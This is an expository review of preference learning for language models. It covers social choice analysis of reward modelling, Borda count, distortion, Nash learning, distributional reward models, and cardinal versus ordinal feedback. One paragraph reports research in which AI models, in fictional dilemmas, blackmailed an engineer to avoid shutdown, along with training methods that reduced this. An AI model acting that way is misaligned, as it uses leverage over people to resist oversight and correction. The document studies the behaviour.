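If a click doesn't show why someone made a choice, developers could collect the reasons and build principles from them. Bell and colleagues used the reasons HelpSteer2 annotators wrote for their choices and PRISM participants' written statements about how a model should behave. Language models turned this material into general principles, software grouped the similar ones, and a model summarised each group. They kept five principles from each source. For comparison, they made a second list with an existing method that infers principles from choices alone.

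Of 51 people who compared the lists, 41 personally preferred the new one and 40 would choose it to govern AI for the US population. The researchers also trained two versions of a small model, Mistral-7B, on the two lists and gave them 100 provocative prompts. They found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the replies from the version trained on the new list and in 37% of those from the other.

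The experiment cannot show that the annotators' reasons made the difference, because the new list also drew on the PRISM statements, which probably mattered more. Participants gave their views on each list twice, and all 70 responses that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new list. These themes are rare in the HelpSteer2 reasons. Words related to fairness appeared in 0.7% of them, compared with 11.5% of the PRISM statements.

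Bell and colleagues explain that gap well. Annotators comment on what differs between two replies, and replies from a well-trained model seldom differ in whether they are bigoted or dangerous. Comparisons therefore reveal little about the values that a model's replies already meet, however important those values are to people.

When another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, the new list lost its advantage, with average agreement of 4.4 out of 5 compared with 4.6 for the principles inferred from choices alone. This fits a warning from Ghafouri and colleagues that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered, so their agreement may be another non-attitude. They add that "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" may get different levels of support. Bell and colleagues regard their lists as candidates that people should discuss and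 ratify, and until that happens, the main evidence for the new list is that people preferred it.

### Comparing a specification with public judgments

OpenAI's written standard is the Model Spec, first published in 2024. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as an evolving document containing both background values and explicit rules. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries to see whether they agreed with the Model Spec. Each person ranked four replies to each of five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings, without reading the document. OpenAI then gave the Model Spec to GPT-5 Thinking and had it rank the same replies.

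People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret as support for the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model read the document, so the model might have matched people nearly as well without the document. A run without it would show how much the text contributed. It would also help to know how often participants agreed with one another, since that limits how well any single ranking can match them all.

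OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes to the Model Spec. In an automatic method, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to people's. In a manual method, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. From one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automatic method missed.

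After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals and rejected or postponed others. It had reasons to look beyond the rankings. For example, someone judging one political message is not considering what happens when a model can write millions of them. But OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants, and it acknowledges that such a heavily automated process may not be legitimate enough. The process falls short of the negotiated agreement that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in mind, because OpenAI alone wrote the standard, chose the prompts and decided which objections to accept.

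### Training with explanations

A standard also has to affect what a model does in situations its developer did not foresee. Anthropic had found that models from several companies sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of preventing this in older Claude models. Training on cases much like the test improved test scores but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Documents about Anthropic's constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well also helped.

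Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a short summary of the research, reports that example replies with ethical deliberation cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 3%, while the same replies without it cut the rate only to 15%. It also reports that about 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of advice on dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test.

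These results support the idea that reasons carry over to new situations better than verdicts alone. They are weaker evidence against preference data, because the 3% and the 15% both came from training on example replies rather than comparisons. Blackmail is also an easy case, since hardly anyone would defend it. The man who wants a betting tip is a harder one, because a developer would have to decide how much the man's freedom counts against his interests before explaining to a model how it should answer him.

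## What a single score computes when people disagree

A developer who writes down a standard has to decide openly how much each person's interests count, but when a developer pools comparisons into one score, the training procedure determines this. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn many people's preferences into one decision, can identify the rule the procedure follows.

### Hidden context

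*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a comparison but isn't given to the reward model. This usually includes who the annotator was, and can include the instruction they were following, their mood or the day of the week. Merging the two halves of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data creates hidden context, because the reward model's input doesn't show whether an annotator was judging helpfulness or harm.

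In their main example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom are well off. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose an answer without aid information is worth 0.1 to 80% of students, and an answer with it is worth 0. For the other 20%, the answer with the information is worth 1 and the answer without it is worth 0. The average benefits are:

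without aid information: (0.8 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.08

with aid information: (0.8 × 0) + (0.2 × 1) = 0.20

If every student picks the answer worth more to them, the answer without the information gets 80% of the votes. The reward model predicts these votes perfectly by scoring that answer 1.39 higher, even though the answer's average benefit is less than half the other's.

### What the pooled score ranks

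With more than two answers, the pooled score follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks answers by their average rate of winning against the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, a Bradley-Terry fit always ranks answers this way.

The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that, at the best fit, A's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda count. Raising A's score raises its predicted win rate against every other answer. At the best fit, a small change to A's score no longer helps, so the predictions that are too high for A exactly balance those that are too low.

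Next, imagine sliding a score up and down among the fitted scores and working out its average predicted win rate at each point. That average always rises with the score. So if A has a higher Borda count than B, A must also have the higher score. (This step counts an answer's comparison with itself as a tie, which does not affect the order.)

The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a separate, freely chosen score for each answer. Real projects don't fully meet these conditions, so the theorem describes the goal of training rather than its exact result.

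Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average benefit when people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. This assumption is close to the defenders' view that disagreement is noise. It fails in the student example because opinions vary far more about one answer than about the other.

They also show that an answer's Borda count is its average percentile, meaning the share of answers that each person ranks below it, averaged over people. A student who desperately needs an answer affects its count no more than a student who slightly prefers it, if both rank it in the same place. This hurts the low-income students, but it also stops a few people with extreme wishes from outweighing everyone else.

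### How a third answer changes the order

Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B head to head, but B has the higher Borda count:

A: (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6

B: (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7

C: (0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.2

The best-fitting scores put B about 0.30 above A. They get every pair somewhat wrong, and they reverse the result between A and B.

| Comparison | Actual share | Share the scores predict |
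|---|---|---|
| Prefer A to B | 60% | 42% |
| Prefer A to C | 60% | 78% |
| Prefer B to C | 100% | 82% |

With β at 0.1, further training would in theory turn even odds between A and B into odds of about 21 to 1 for B. If the developer had never included C, the odds would be about 58 to 1 for A.

C could be a clumsier paraphrase of B. Everyone would then prefer B to C, and the people who prefer B to A would also prefer C to A. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, warn that Borda count is very sensitive to such near-duplicates, which are common when one model writes all the candidate answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. The developer then has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as neighbours.

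The result also depends on how often the developer shows each pair. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) that when no scores can reproduce all the win rates, the fitted scores are the closest match, weighted by how often each pair appears. In this example, A overtakes B once annotators see A and B together more than twice as often as each of the other pairs.

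B may still be the better choice, because nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, though critics complain that it rewards blandness. They also note that many developers reduce each pair to a majority label before training. Even if a developer means only to clean the data, this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which counts how many rivals an answer beats by majority and makes A the winner.

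### Voting axioms that reward learning breaks

Social choice theorists judge voting rules by axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable rule should meet. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, test reward learning against two of them:

- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule should produce that ranking.
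- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers one answer to another, the rule should rank it higher.

The example above breaks the majority axiom, because majorities support the order A, B, C but the scores give B, A, C. When the fit can set each answer's score independently, it satisfies Pareto optimality, as all standard voting rules do. Ge and colleagues prove that this guarantee can fail when the reward model calculates scores from features of the text, which it must do to score new answers.

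Their proof uses a score that is a weighted sum of two features, such as detail and warmth. Answer A has two units of detail and one of warmth, B has one of each, and C has neither. Suppose 60% of people rank them A, B, C and the rest rank them in reverse. Every pair then splits 60–40, so the best fit spaces the three scores evenly. But A has one more unit of detail than B, while B has one more unit of each feature than C. The two gaps in score can be equal only if warmth has zero weight.

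Suppose the data also includes a near-copy of each answer with slightly less detail, and the copy of C is slightly warmer too. Everyone may prefer this copy to C, the majority because they value warmth highly and the minority because they dislike detail. But the fitted score rewards only detail, so it ranks the copy below C. Giving warmth enough weight to correct this would make the predictions worse for pairs with larger differences, which matter more to the fit.

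The same failure affects a wide class of training losses, including Bradley-Terry. Ge and colleagues design a rule that avoids it. The rule considers only rankings that the features allow and that respect every unanimous preference. It then fills each place in turn with the available answer that beats the most others by majority. The rule satisfies both axioms, and the only preference data it needs are which answer the majority prefers in each pair and which preferences are unanimous.

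These proofs show that failures are possible, not that they are common. Ge and colleagues also hold the features fixed, while developers usually train them along with the score. Halpern and colleagues cite later work that extends the unanimity failure to more flexible models.

### Why annotators can gain by misreporting

Borda count gives people a reason to misstate their preferences. If all of A's supporters in the three-answer example claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall from 0.7 to 0.4 and C's would rise to 0.5, leaving A first with 0.6. A would win even if only just over a third of them did this.

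Ratings have a similar weakness. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one person thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. By reporting 0, that person lowers the average from 5 to 4, closer to their own view. The median would be 6 either way. The median protects against misreporting in the special case where each person wants the final rating to be as close as possible to their own. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, in general, every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards misreporting.

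To manipulate the result, people need some idea of how others will vote. A contractor who judges scattered pairs has little idea of this, and often no stake in the outcome. The risk is greater when a company invites public feedback on a political topic and an organised group knows which answers it wants to defeat.

### How much average benefit can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use a ratio called distortion to measure how much benefit is lost when people's preferences are pooled. Distortion is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit a method delivers, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that some population gets half the average benefit it could have had.

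They assume that each answer gives each user a benefit between 0 and 1, and that each user's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with t times the difference in benefit in place of the difference in scores. They call t the temperature, and a higher t means more decisive choices. At t = 5, a user picks the better answer 99.3% of the time when the difference in benefit is 1, but only 62% of the time when it is 0.1. How often users pick the better answer therefore gives some information about how much they care. If the students chose this way, the answer with aid information would win with 50.1% of the votes. At t = 10, it would lose again, with about 42%.

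Some loss is unavoidable, even with unlimited data. No method can guarantee a distortion below:

(t / 2) × (1 + e^(−t)) / (1 − e^(−t))

At t = 5 this is 2.53. To see why, suppose answer A is worth 1 to about 2.5% of users and nothing to the rest, while every other answer is worth 0.01 to the rest and nothing to the 2.5%. The small group nearly always votes for A, and the large group votes against it only slightly more than half the time. The two effects cancel, so every pair splits 50–50 and the votes can't be used to identify A, although its average benefit is about 2.5 times that of any other answer. If there are many answers, a method that has to guess will rarely pick A.

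This argument covers any method that takes one comparison from each user. With several comparisons per user, some methods might identify the small group from its pattern of votes. But if an answer loses to every other answer, RLHF and some other methods output it no more often than random choice would. The same limit applies to these methods even with several comparisons per user.

RLHF can do worse than this limit. With no restriction on how far the model moves from its starting point, RLHF's distortion at t = 5 is above 2.53 and at most 6.4. As t grows, its distortion can be about twice the unavoidable amount. If the model's movement is restricted, the distortion can grow exponentially with t. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

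A version of their example at t = 5 shows how the restriction causes trouble:

| Answer | Worth to 97% of users | Worth to 3% of users | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.030 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.970 |

Suppose the starting model almost never gives C, so the permitted change can do little more than shift it between A and B. Users prefer A to B 71% of the time. But if nearly all the comparisons involve C, the scores mostly reflect how often A and B beat C, and B does so slightly more often (3.6% of the time, compared with 3.2% for A). B therefore gets the higher score, and a developer who maximizes the score within the restriction ends up with B. Users get less than a sixth of the benefit A would have given. Adjusting the size of the minority can produce a loss of nearly 9-fold at t = 5 and more than 600-fold at t = 10.

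All these figures are worst cases from populations designed to make the method fail, not measurements of real users. The last example also needs a very lopsided choice of comparisons. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the starting model generates the pairs, which is a common way to collect them.

Their results also apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to visitors' votes. In principle, the top model could be much less useful on average than a lower-ranked one. The site shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, and under some patterns of uneven sampling, the possible loss in average usefulness has no limit.

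### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses a model that predicts which of any two answers people would prefer, rather than one that scores each answer. Training then looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average, much as a good player of rock, paper, scissors mixes moves. With a fixed list of answers and no limit on how far training can move the system from its starting point, the result is a voting rule called maximal lotteries.

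If one answer beats every other by majority, Nash learning always gives that answer. In the three-answer example, it chooses A whether or not C is in the pool. When the majorities form a cycle, it gives a mix of answers. Suppose 40% of people rank the answers A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. Nash learning gives A 50% of the time, C 30%, and B 20%. Borda count picks B, the answer Nash learning gives least often.

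Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning attains the best possible distortion, 2.53 at t = 5, regardless of which pairs people compared or how far the model may move. In the example with the restricted model, it would choose A over B because 71% of votes favour A. But the guarantee concerns the worst case, so Nash learning need not do better for every population. If the students always vote for the answer worth more to them, Nash learning leaves out the aid information too, because 80% vote against it.

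### What the repairs need and what they leave open

The student example shows how much depends on the developer's aim. The table assumes that the developer knows what each answer is worth to every student and that each student always votes for the answer worth more to them.

| Aim | Answers with aid information | Benefit to low-income students | Benefit to other students | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
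| Maximise the pooled score | 0% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Maximise average benefit | 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Avoid answers that divide people | 0% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Do the best for the worse-off group | 9% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Give answers in proportion to votes | 20% | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Give each student their preferred answer | 20% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

Siththaranjan and colleagues train distributional reward models, which output a range of scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that hidden context matters. One version outputs an average and a spread, and another gives the probability of each of ten possible scores. Neither version requires information about the annotators.

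They tested both on HH-RLHF. Reward models could infer from the original prompts whether an annotator had been judging helpfulness or harm, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. They then used 187 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into harmful behaviour, to check whether each reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one. The cautious versions score an answer by the bottom 1% of its range of possible scores.

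| Reward model | Preferred the harmful reply | Matched annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten possible scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten possible scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The range alone did not help. Both new models did worse than the ordinary one until the researchers added caution. The researchers also deliberately mixed two instructions for the test, and many of the labels came from an AI. Disagreements between people may be harder to detect than differences between those instructions.

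The developer still has to choose how cautious to be, and caution penalizes any answer that people disagree about. That works well for jailbreaks but badly for the students. The answer with aid information has the higher average, 0.20, but its standard deviation is 0.40, compared with 0.04 for the other answer. A cautious model would leave the information out even if it had learned these numbers perfectly.

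A separate range for each answer also doesn't record who holds which view. Suppose a task has two steps, and each benefits half the users. The ranges look the same whether the same half benefits both times or each half benefits once. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, point out that this matters more for tasks with several steps than for single answers. Their method instead learns a set of complete reward models. It starts with random candidates and goes through the comparisons in random order, keeping only the candidates that agree with each one and skipping any comparison that would eliminate all those left. Repeating this with new orders, and adding small random changes to the survivors, produces reward models that suit different groups. The method needs no group labels, but someone still has to decide which reward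 model applies to whom.

**Group-aware objectives.** *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) describes MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 proposal that models several groups of users and trains for the worst-off group. The developer needs to know each annotator's group or have enough of each person's choices to infer it. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about how people form preferences, two comparisons from each person are enough to recover the mix of views in a population. One comparison each is not enough, because a 50–50 split could mean that everyone is indifferent or that two equal camps have strong opposing preferences.

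The developer also has to decide who counts as worst off. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so two groups' scores can't be compared until the developer sets a baseline for each. In the table, equal treatment leaves both groups with 0.09, and low-income students see the aid information only 9% of the time. If the developer counted the other students' loss of 0.1 as trivial, the same aim would give a very different result.

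Conitzer and colleagues would make such choices explicit. In one of their proposals, a model predicts how each member of a representative sample would rate an answer, and the developer chooses a formula to combine the ratings. This requires data on individual annotators and a decision about which population the sample should represent.

**Randomised voting rules.** A model could give each answer in proportion to its support, or use the mix that Nash learning finds. The developer can use either approach without knowing who the annotators are. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that variety may be fairer on controversial questions, where any single answer leaves something out. They also suggest choosing several answers and listing them together, which would let every student see the aid information. The developer has to decide where chance is acceptable, because if 5% of annotators prefer a dangerous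 answer, a proportional rule will give it to one user in 20.

**Personalisation.** Giving each student the answer they prefer does best in the table because the two groups no longer have to share one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that build each person's reward from a few components shared by all users and estimate the weights from a handful of that person's choices. These methods need several comparisons linked to the same person, and a new user has none. The assistant could instead get the hidden context by asking whether a student needs financial aid.

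Personalisation can also narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe, and Halpern and colleagues cite calls to limit it. For example, a student who has never heard of the Pell Grant might reject an answer about it, and a system that learned from that choice would stop mentioning a grant the student needs.

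## Why comparisons do not show how much a difference matters

A model that served only one person would have no conflicts between users to resolve, but it could still misjudge which of its mistakes matter most to that person. Suppose a developer shows the person two models' answers to each of three prompts and asks which is better, and the person responds sincerely and consistently. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example in which model A corrects a dangerous medical error and model B improves the style of two other answers.

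| Prompt | Model with the better answer | How much the difference matters |
|---|---|---|
| Medical question | A | 100 |
| Second question | B | 0.2 |
| Third question | B | 0.2 |

B leads 2 to 1 if we count wins, but A leads 100 to 0.4 if we weight each win by its importance. Ordinal feedback, which records only which answer is better, is enough to count wins, but weighting them requires cardinal feedback, which also records how much better the answer is.

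### An impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only ordinal feedback can always find the model a person would like most among those it could produce. Two models that differ on two prompts are enough to prove this. Suppose one gives the better answer to a medical question and the other writes the better poem. Ann and Ben agree on both points, but Ann cares more about the medical answer and Ben cares more about the poem. Their comparisons are identical, so any method will choose the same model for both, and it will be the wrong one for either Ann or Ben. More comparisons of this kind would not help, because Ann and Ben would agree on those too.

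The theorem matters only when a developer has to make trade-offs. A model that gave the best answer to every prompt would suit both of them. But training that improves answers to some prompts can worsen answers to others. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test pairs through a DPO run, the average loss fell, but the loss on 27 pairs ended higher than it started.

Comparisons lack a common unit across prompts. Multiplying the scores for one prompt by 100 can change which model has the highest total without changing which answer wins on any prompt.

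*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out that the size of a preference also matters when results are uncertain. Suppose one approach gives an excellent reply 95% of the time and a harmful one 5% of the time, while another always gives a mediocre reply. If the excellent, mediocre and harmful replies are worth 1, 0.8 and 0, the risky approach is better, with an average of 0.95. If the harmful reply is worth −100, the risky approach is worse, with an average of −4.05. The person ranks the three replies in the same order in both cases, so the ranking can't show which approach is better.

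### What choice frequencies measure

Bradley-Terry scores estimate the size of the difference between two options from how often people make mistakes when comparing them. This assumes that people make more mistakes when the options are close. But the rate of mistakes depends on how easily people can see a difference, which may have little to do with how much it matters.

Whitfill and Slocum compare an obvious spelling mistake with dangerously wrong health advice. If a person rejects a misspelt answer 99% of the time and an answer recommending a lethal dose 99.9% of the time, the fitted gaps are 4.6 and 6.9, so the lethal dose counts only 1.5 times as much as the spelling mistake. For it to count 500 times as much, the ratio in the opening example, the person would have to choose the lethal dose only about once in 10⁹⁹⁸ comparisons. If noticing the lethal dose takes expertise, its gap could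 be smaller than the spelling mistake's.

People also make mistakes at some minimum rate. If 10% of choices are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, no option can win more than 95% of the time, and the better answer may win that often whether the other contains a spelling mistake or a lethal dose. A perfectly consistent person's choices reveal even less, because the preferred answer always wins and a larger gap between the scores always fits better. The scores then depend on when the developer stops training and on how the reward model generalises from other pairs. In practice, most pairs are judged only once.

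*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) shows mathematically that extreme frequencies also make the scores sensitive to small changes in the estimates. Suppose A and B each beat a third answer 99% of the time. Bradley-Terry then predicts an even split between A and B. If the estimate for A rises to 99.9%, the model predicts that A beats B 91% of the time.

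Even where frequencies reflect strength, the developer has to know how to convert one into the other. In another version of the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of choosing A is A's value divided by the sum of both values. If people choose A 80% of the time, A's value is four times B's, but the values could be 0.8 and 0.2 or 0.08 and 0.02, and the first gap is ten times the second. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) proves that training can go badly wrong if people choose this way.

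### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum collected cardinal feedback by asking annotators the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Money is a common unit, so one improvement worth $5 should count as much as five worth $1. They then adapted DPO so that the gap between two answers' scores would match the stated payment.

Five annotators, a mix of students and freelancers, gave over 25,000 of these judgments on prompts from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. They reported informally that naming an amount took about 6–10% longer than only choosing. On a small set of shared pairs, their judgments matched about 67% of the time.

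In one example, an annotator valued a full answer about data structures 6.34 more than an answer that read "#NAME?". In another, the preferred explanation of "nuclear family" was only slightly more formal and informative, and was valued 0.13 more than the alternative. Both amounts are sensible, but "#NAME?" is a spreadsheet error message, so the original rejected answer was probably lost in a file conversion.

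The model trained on payments predicted new payments with 56% less squared error than the model trained on choices. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that payments contain information about strength of preference that Bradley-Terry misses. But the test measured how well the models predicted payments, and only the first model had trained on payments. Even if the payments were pure noise, that model could learn to predict the average payment every time. Its squared error would then be half that of a model whose predictions had the same average and spread as the payments but were unrelated to them.

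In a more convincing test, annotators judged three prompts on which two models differed, then chose the model they preferred overall. The method based on payments matched their choice in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, so comparisons alone were usually enough. The researchers had piloted several designs and expanded this one after seeing promising results, which makes an inflated estimate more likely.

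They then trained Mistral-7B both ways on the real data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified each test pair by whether its answers differed mainly in substance or style.

| Test | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Scored the preferred answer higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, pairs that differed in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, pairs that differed in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
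| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 33.3% | 33.7% |
| MMLU, an exam-style benchmark | 56.7% | 56.4% |

The pattern fits the theory, which predicts better priorities rather than more knowledge. However, both models were barely better than chance at picking the preferred answer. The results also varied a lot with β, which limits how far training can shift the model. With β at 0.01 the first row became 50% and 65%, and with β at 0.25 both figures were 34%. The style percentages match six and five out of nine, so they may be based on very few pairs. In a simulation, the cardinal method earned 50% more average reward than DPO when given exact sizes, but the simulation did not test whether people can supply them.

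Nobody in the study paid anything, and people tend to exaggerate what they would pay. In *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) found a median ratio of hypothetical to actual payments of 1.35 across 28 studies. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 87 studies, reports exaggeration by a factor of two. Equal exaggeration would do no harm because it would multiply every gap by the same number, but Murphy and colleagues also found that the ratios were heavily skewed, with some far above the median.

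Researchers can ask people to pay real money for a whole model more easily than for a single answer. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised models, participants bid for weekly subscriptions to four assistants. The researchers picked one assistant at random and sold it at cost to everyone who had bid at least that much. A bid determined whether a participant bought the subscription but did not affect its price, so nobody could gain by misstating what it was worth to them. Such bids can show which model someone values most, but not which of its answers need fixing.

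### A limit that more data does not remove

Zhao and colleagues reach a related result for a developer with unlimited, error-free comparisons and annotators who never disagree. They assume that a language model learns a fixed set of "circuits", or ways of answering, before post-training, and that post-training only changes which circuit handles which query. Queries far outnumber circuits, and the model cannot always tell which circuit suits a query.

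Under those assumptions, every training method that relies on comparisons fails for some set of values. For those values, the best model the developer could have trained is better than the one the method produces by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of circuits. The argument resembles the one about distortion across users, with queries in place of voters.

In a version of their example, a model cannot tell three queries apart and has to use one approach for all of them:

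| Approach | Value on query 1 | Value on query 2 | Value on query 3 | Total value | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Specialised | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

An approach gets two Borda points for coming first on a query and one for coming second. RLHF follows the Borda count, so it picks the quick approach, even though the careful one, which never comes first, has the highest total value.

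Zhao and colleagues think this helps explain why RLHF has done less for reasoning than for following instructions. Reasoning models often recheck their work, which is usually unnecessary but occasionally catches a mistake. The researchers had Gemini 2.0 Pro act as the annotator on 50 questions, choosing between two correct answers, one with rechecking and one without. It usually preferred the one without. But the direct answer was always right, so the test left out the cases where rechecking would have caught a mistake.

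The theorem describes a worst case and does not show that people's actual values cause such a failure. It also applies only when the model cannot tell queries apart. If the model could learn to recognise the third query, it could use the specialised approach there and the quick one elsewhere. The total would be 3, and comparisons would be enough to find that solution.

### Grades, anchors and flags

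Recording how strongly annotators prefer an answer can reduce this problem but does not remove it. Many annotators already say whether an answer is slightly or significantly better, and HelpSteer2 weighted strong preferences three times as heavily as slight ones in training. If a developer counted wins that way in the opening example, A would win 3 to 2. But if B had two more small improvements in style, it would win 4 to 3, even though A would still lead 100 to 0.8 in importance.

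*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has the reward model learn how large a gap in scores each grade represents, instead of setting such weights by hand. On 448 new pairs, the model predicted the grade to within one step on a seven-point scale 73% of the time, compared with 49% for the best earlier method. When it scored the wrong answer higher, the average gap was 87% smaller than for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The 87% figure is hard to interpret because the two models' scores have no common unit, and one model may simply produce smaller numbers. The scale also has a highest grade, so a useless answer and a lethal one may both be rated "significantly worse".

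Another option is to ask which of two *improvements* matters more. Ann and Ben would answer differently, so the impossibility theorem does not apply, even though the question still asks only for a ranking. Kaufmann and colleagues try to infer such rankings from response times, assuming that people decide faster when their preferences are stronger. They compare response times only within groups of similar judgments, such as those by the same annotator. With simulated response times, their method matched Bradley-Terry using 61–83% of the data. Real response times may share the weakness of choice frequencies, since people can quickly reject a spelling mistake even if it matters little.

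Anchored scales tie scores to fixed points. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model that gives each answer an average score and a spread. Comparisons cannot fix the scale of these numbers, because multiplying them all by ten would leave every predicted choice unchanged. The paper therefore adds two quality thresholds, which sort answers into bad, normal and good. If an answer clears a threshold at 0 about 84% of the time and one at 1 half the time, its average must be 1 and its spread about 1. In the experiments, other reward models or AI judges supplied the labels, and the thresholds depended on the range of scores in the dataset. An answer labelled "bad" was thus among the worst in the dataset but not necessarily harmful.

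*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) combines ratings with comparisons by treating each rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of neutral quality. In simulations with a fixed budget, the combination beat either method alone when the order of the best items mattered most, whereas catching lethal advice requires accuracy about the worst items.

Zhao and colleagues suggest two simpler remedies. In the first, annotators call every pair a tie unless one answer is much better. A then wins the opening example 1 to 0, but the model learns nothing about style. In the second, annotators flag especially poor answers and say how large the difference is for a few comparisons. In theory, a small amount of this feedback keeps the loss within a constant factor. If a developer gives the flagged medical error a weight of 50, A wins 50 to 2. Someone still has to choose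 that weight, as people who write medical rubrics do when they give some criteria more points, and a person who finds two harms incomparable may be unable to give a number.

### Whether people can give consistent numbers

The old objection to scores is that people use scales differently. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) quotes the view that a 7 out of 10 is "potentially useless" by itself. The objection is weaker when all the scores come from one person.

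Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested the objection in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven tasks, each given to 100 people. Some people gave numbers and others made comparisons. The researchers then turned the numbers into rankings to see which group made more errors. For the two tasks with no right answer, taglines and image relevance, they counted disagreements between people as errors.

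| Task | Errors, comparisons | Errors, numbers | Median time, comparisons | Median time, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Relevance of images | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparisons were better on all seven tasks, but only slightly on taglines, the task most like judging an AI's answers. The test also measured only whether people got the order right, which is what comparisons are for. Shah and colleagues note that a number contains more information than a comparison, so which method is better overall depends on how noisy the two kinds of answer are. Stated payments avoid part of the problem, because annotators see both answers and put a value on the difference.

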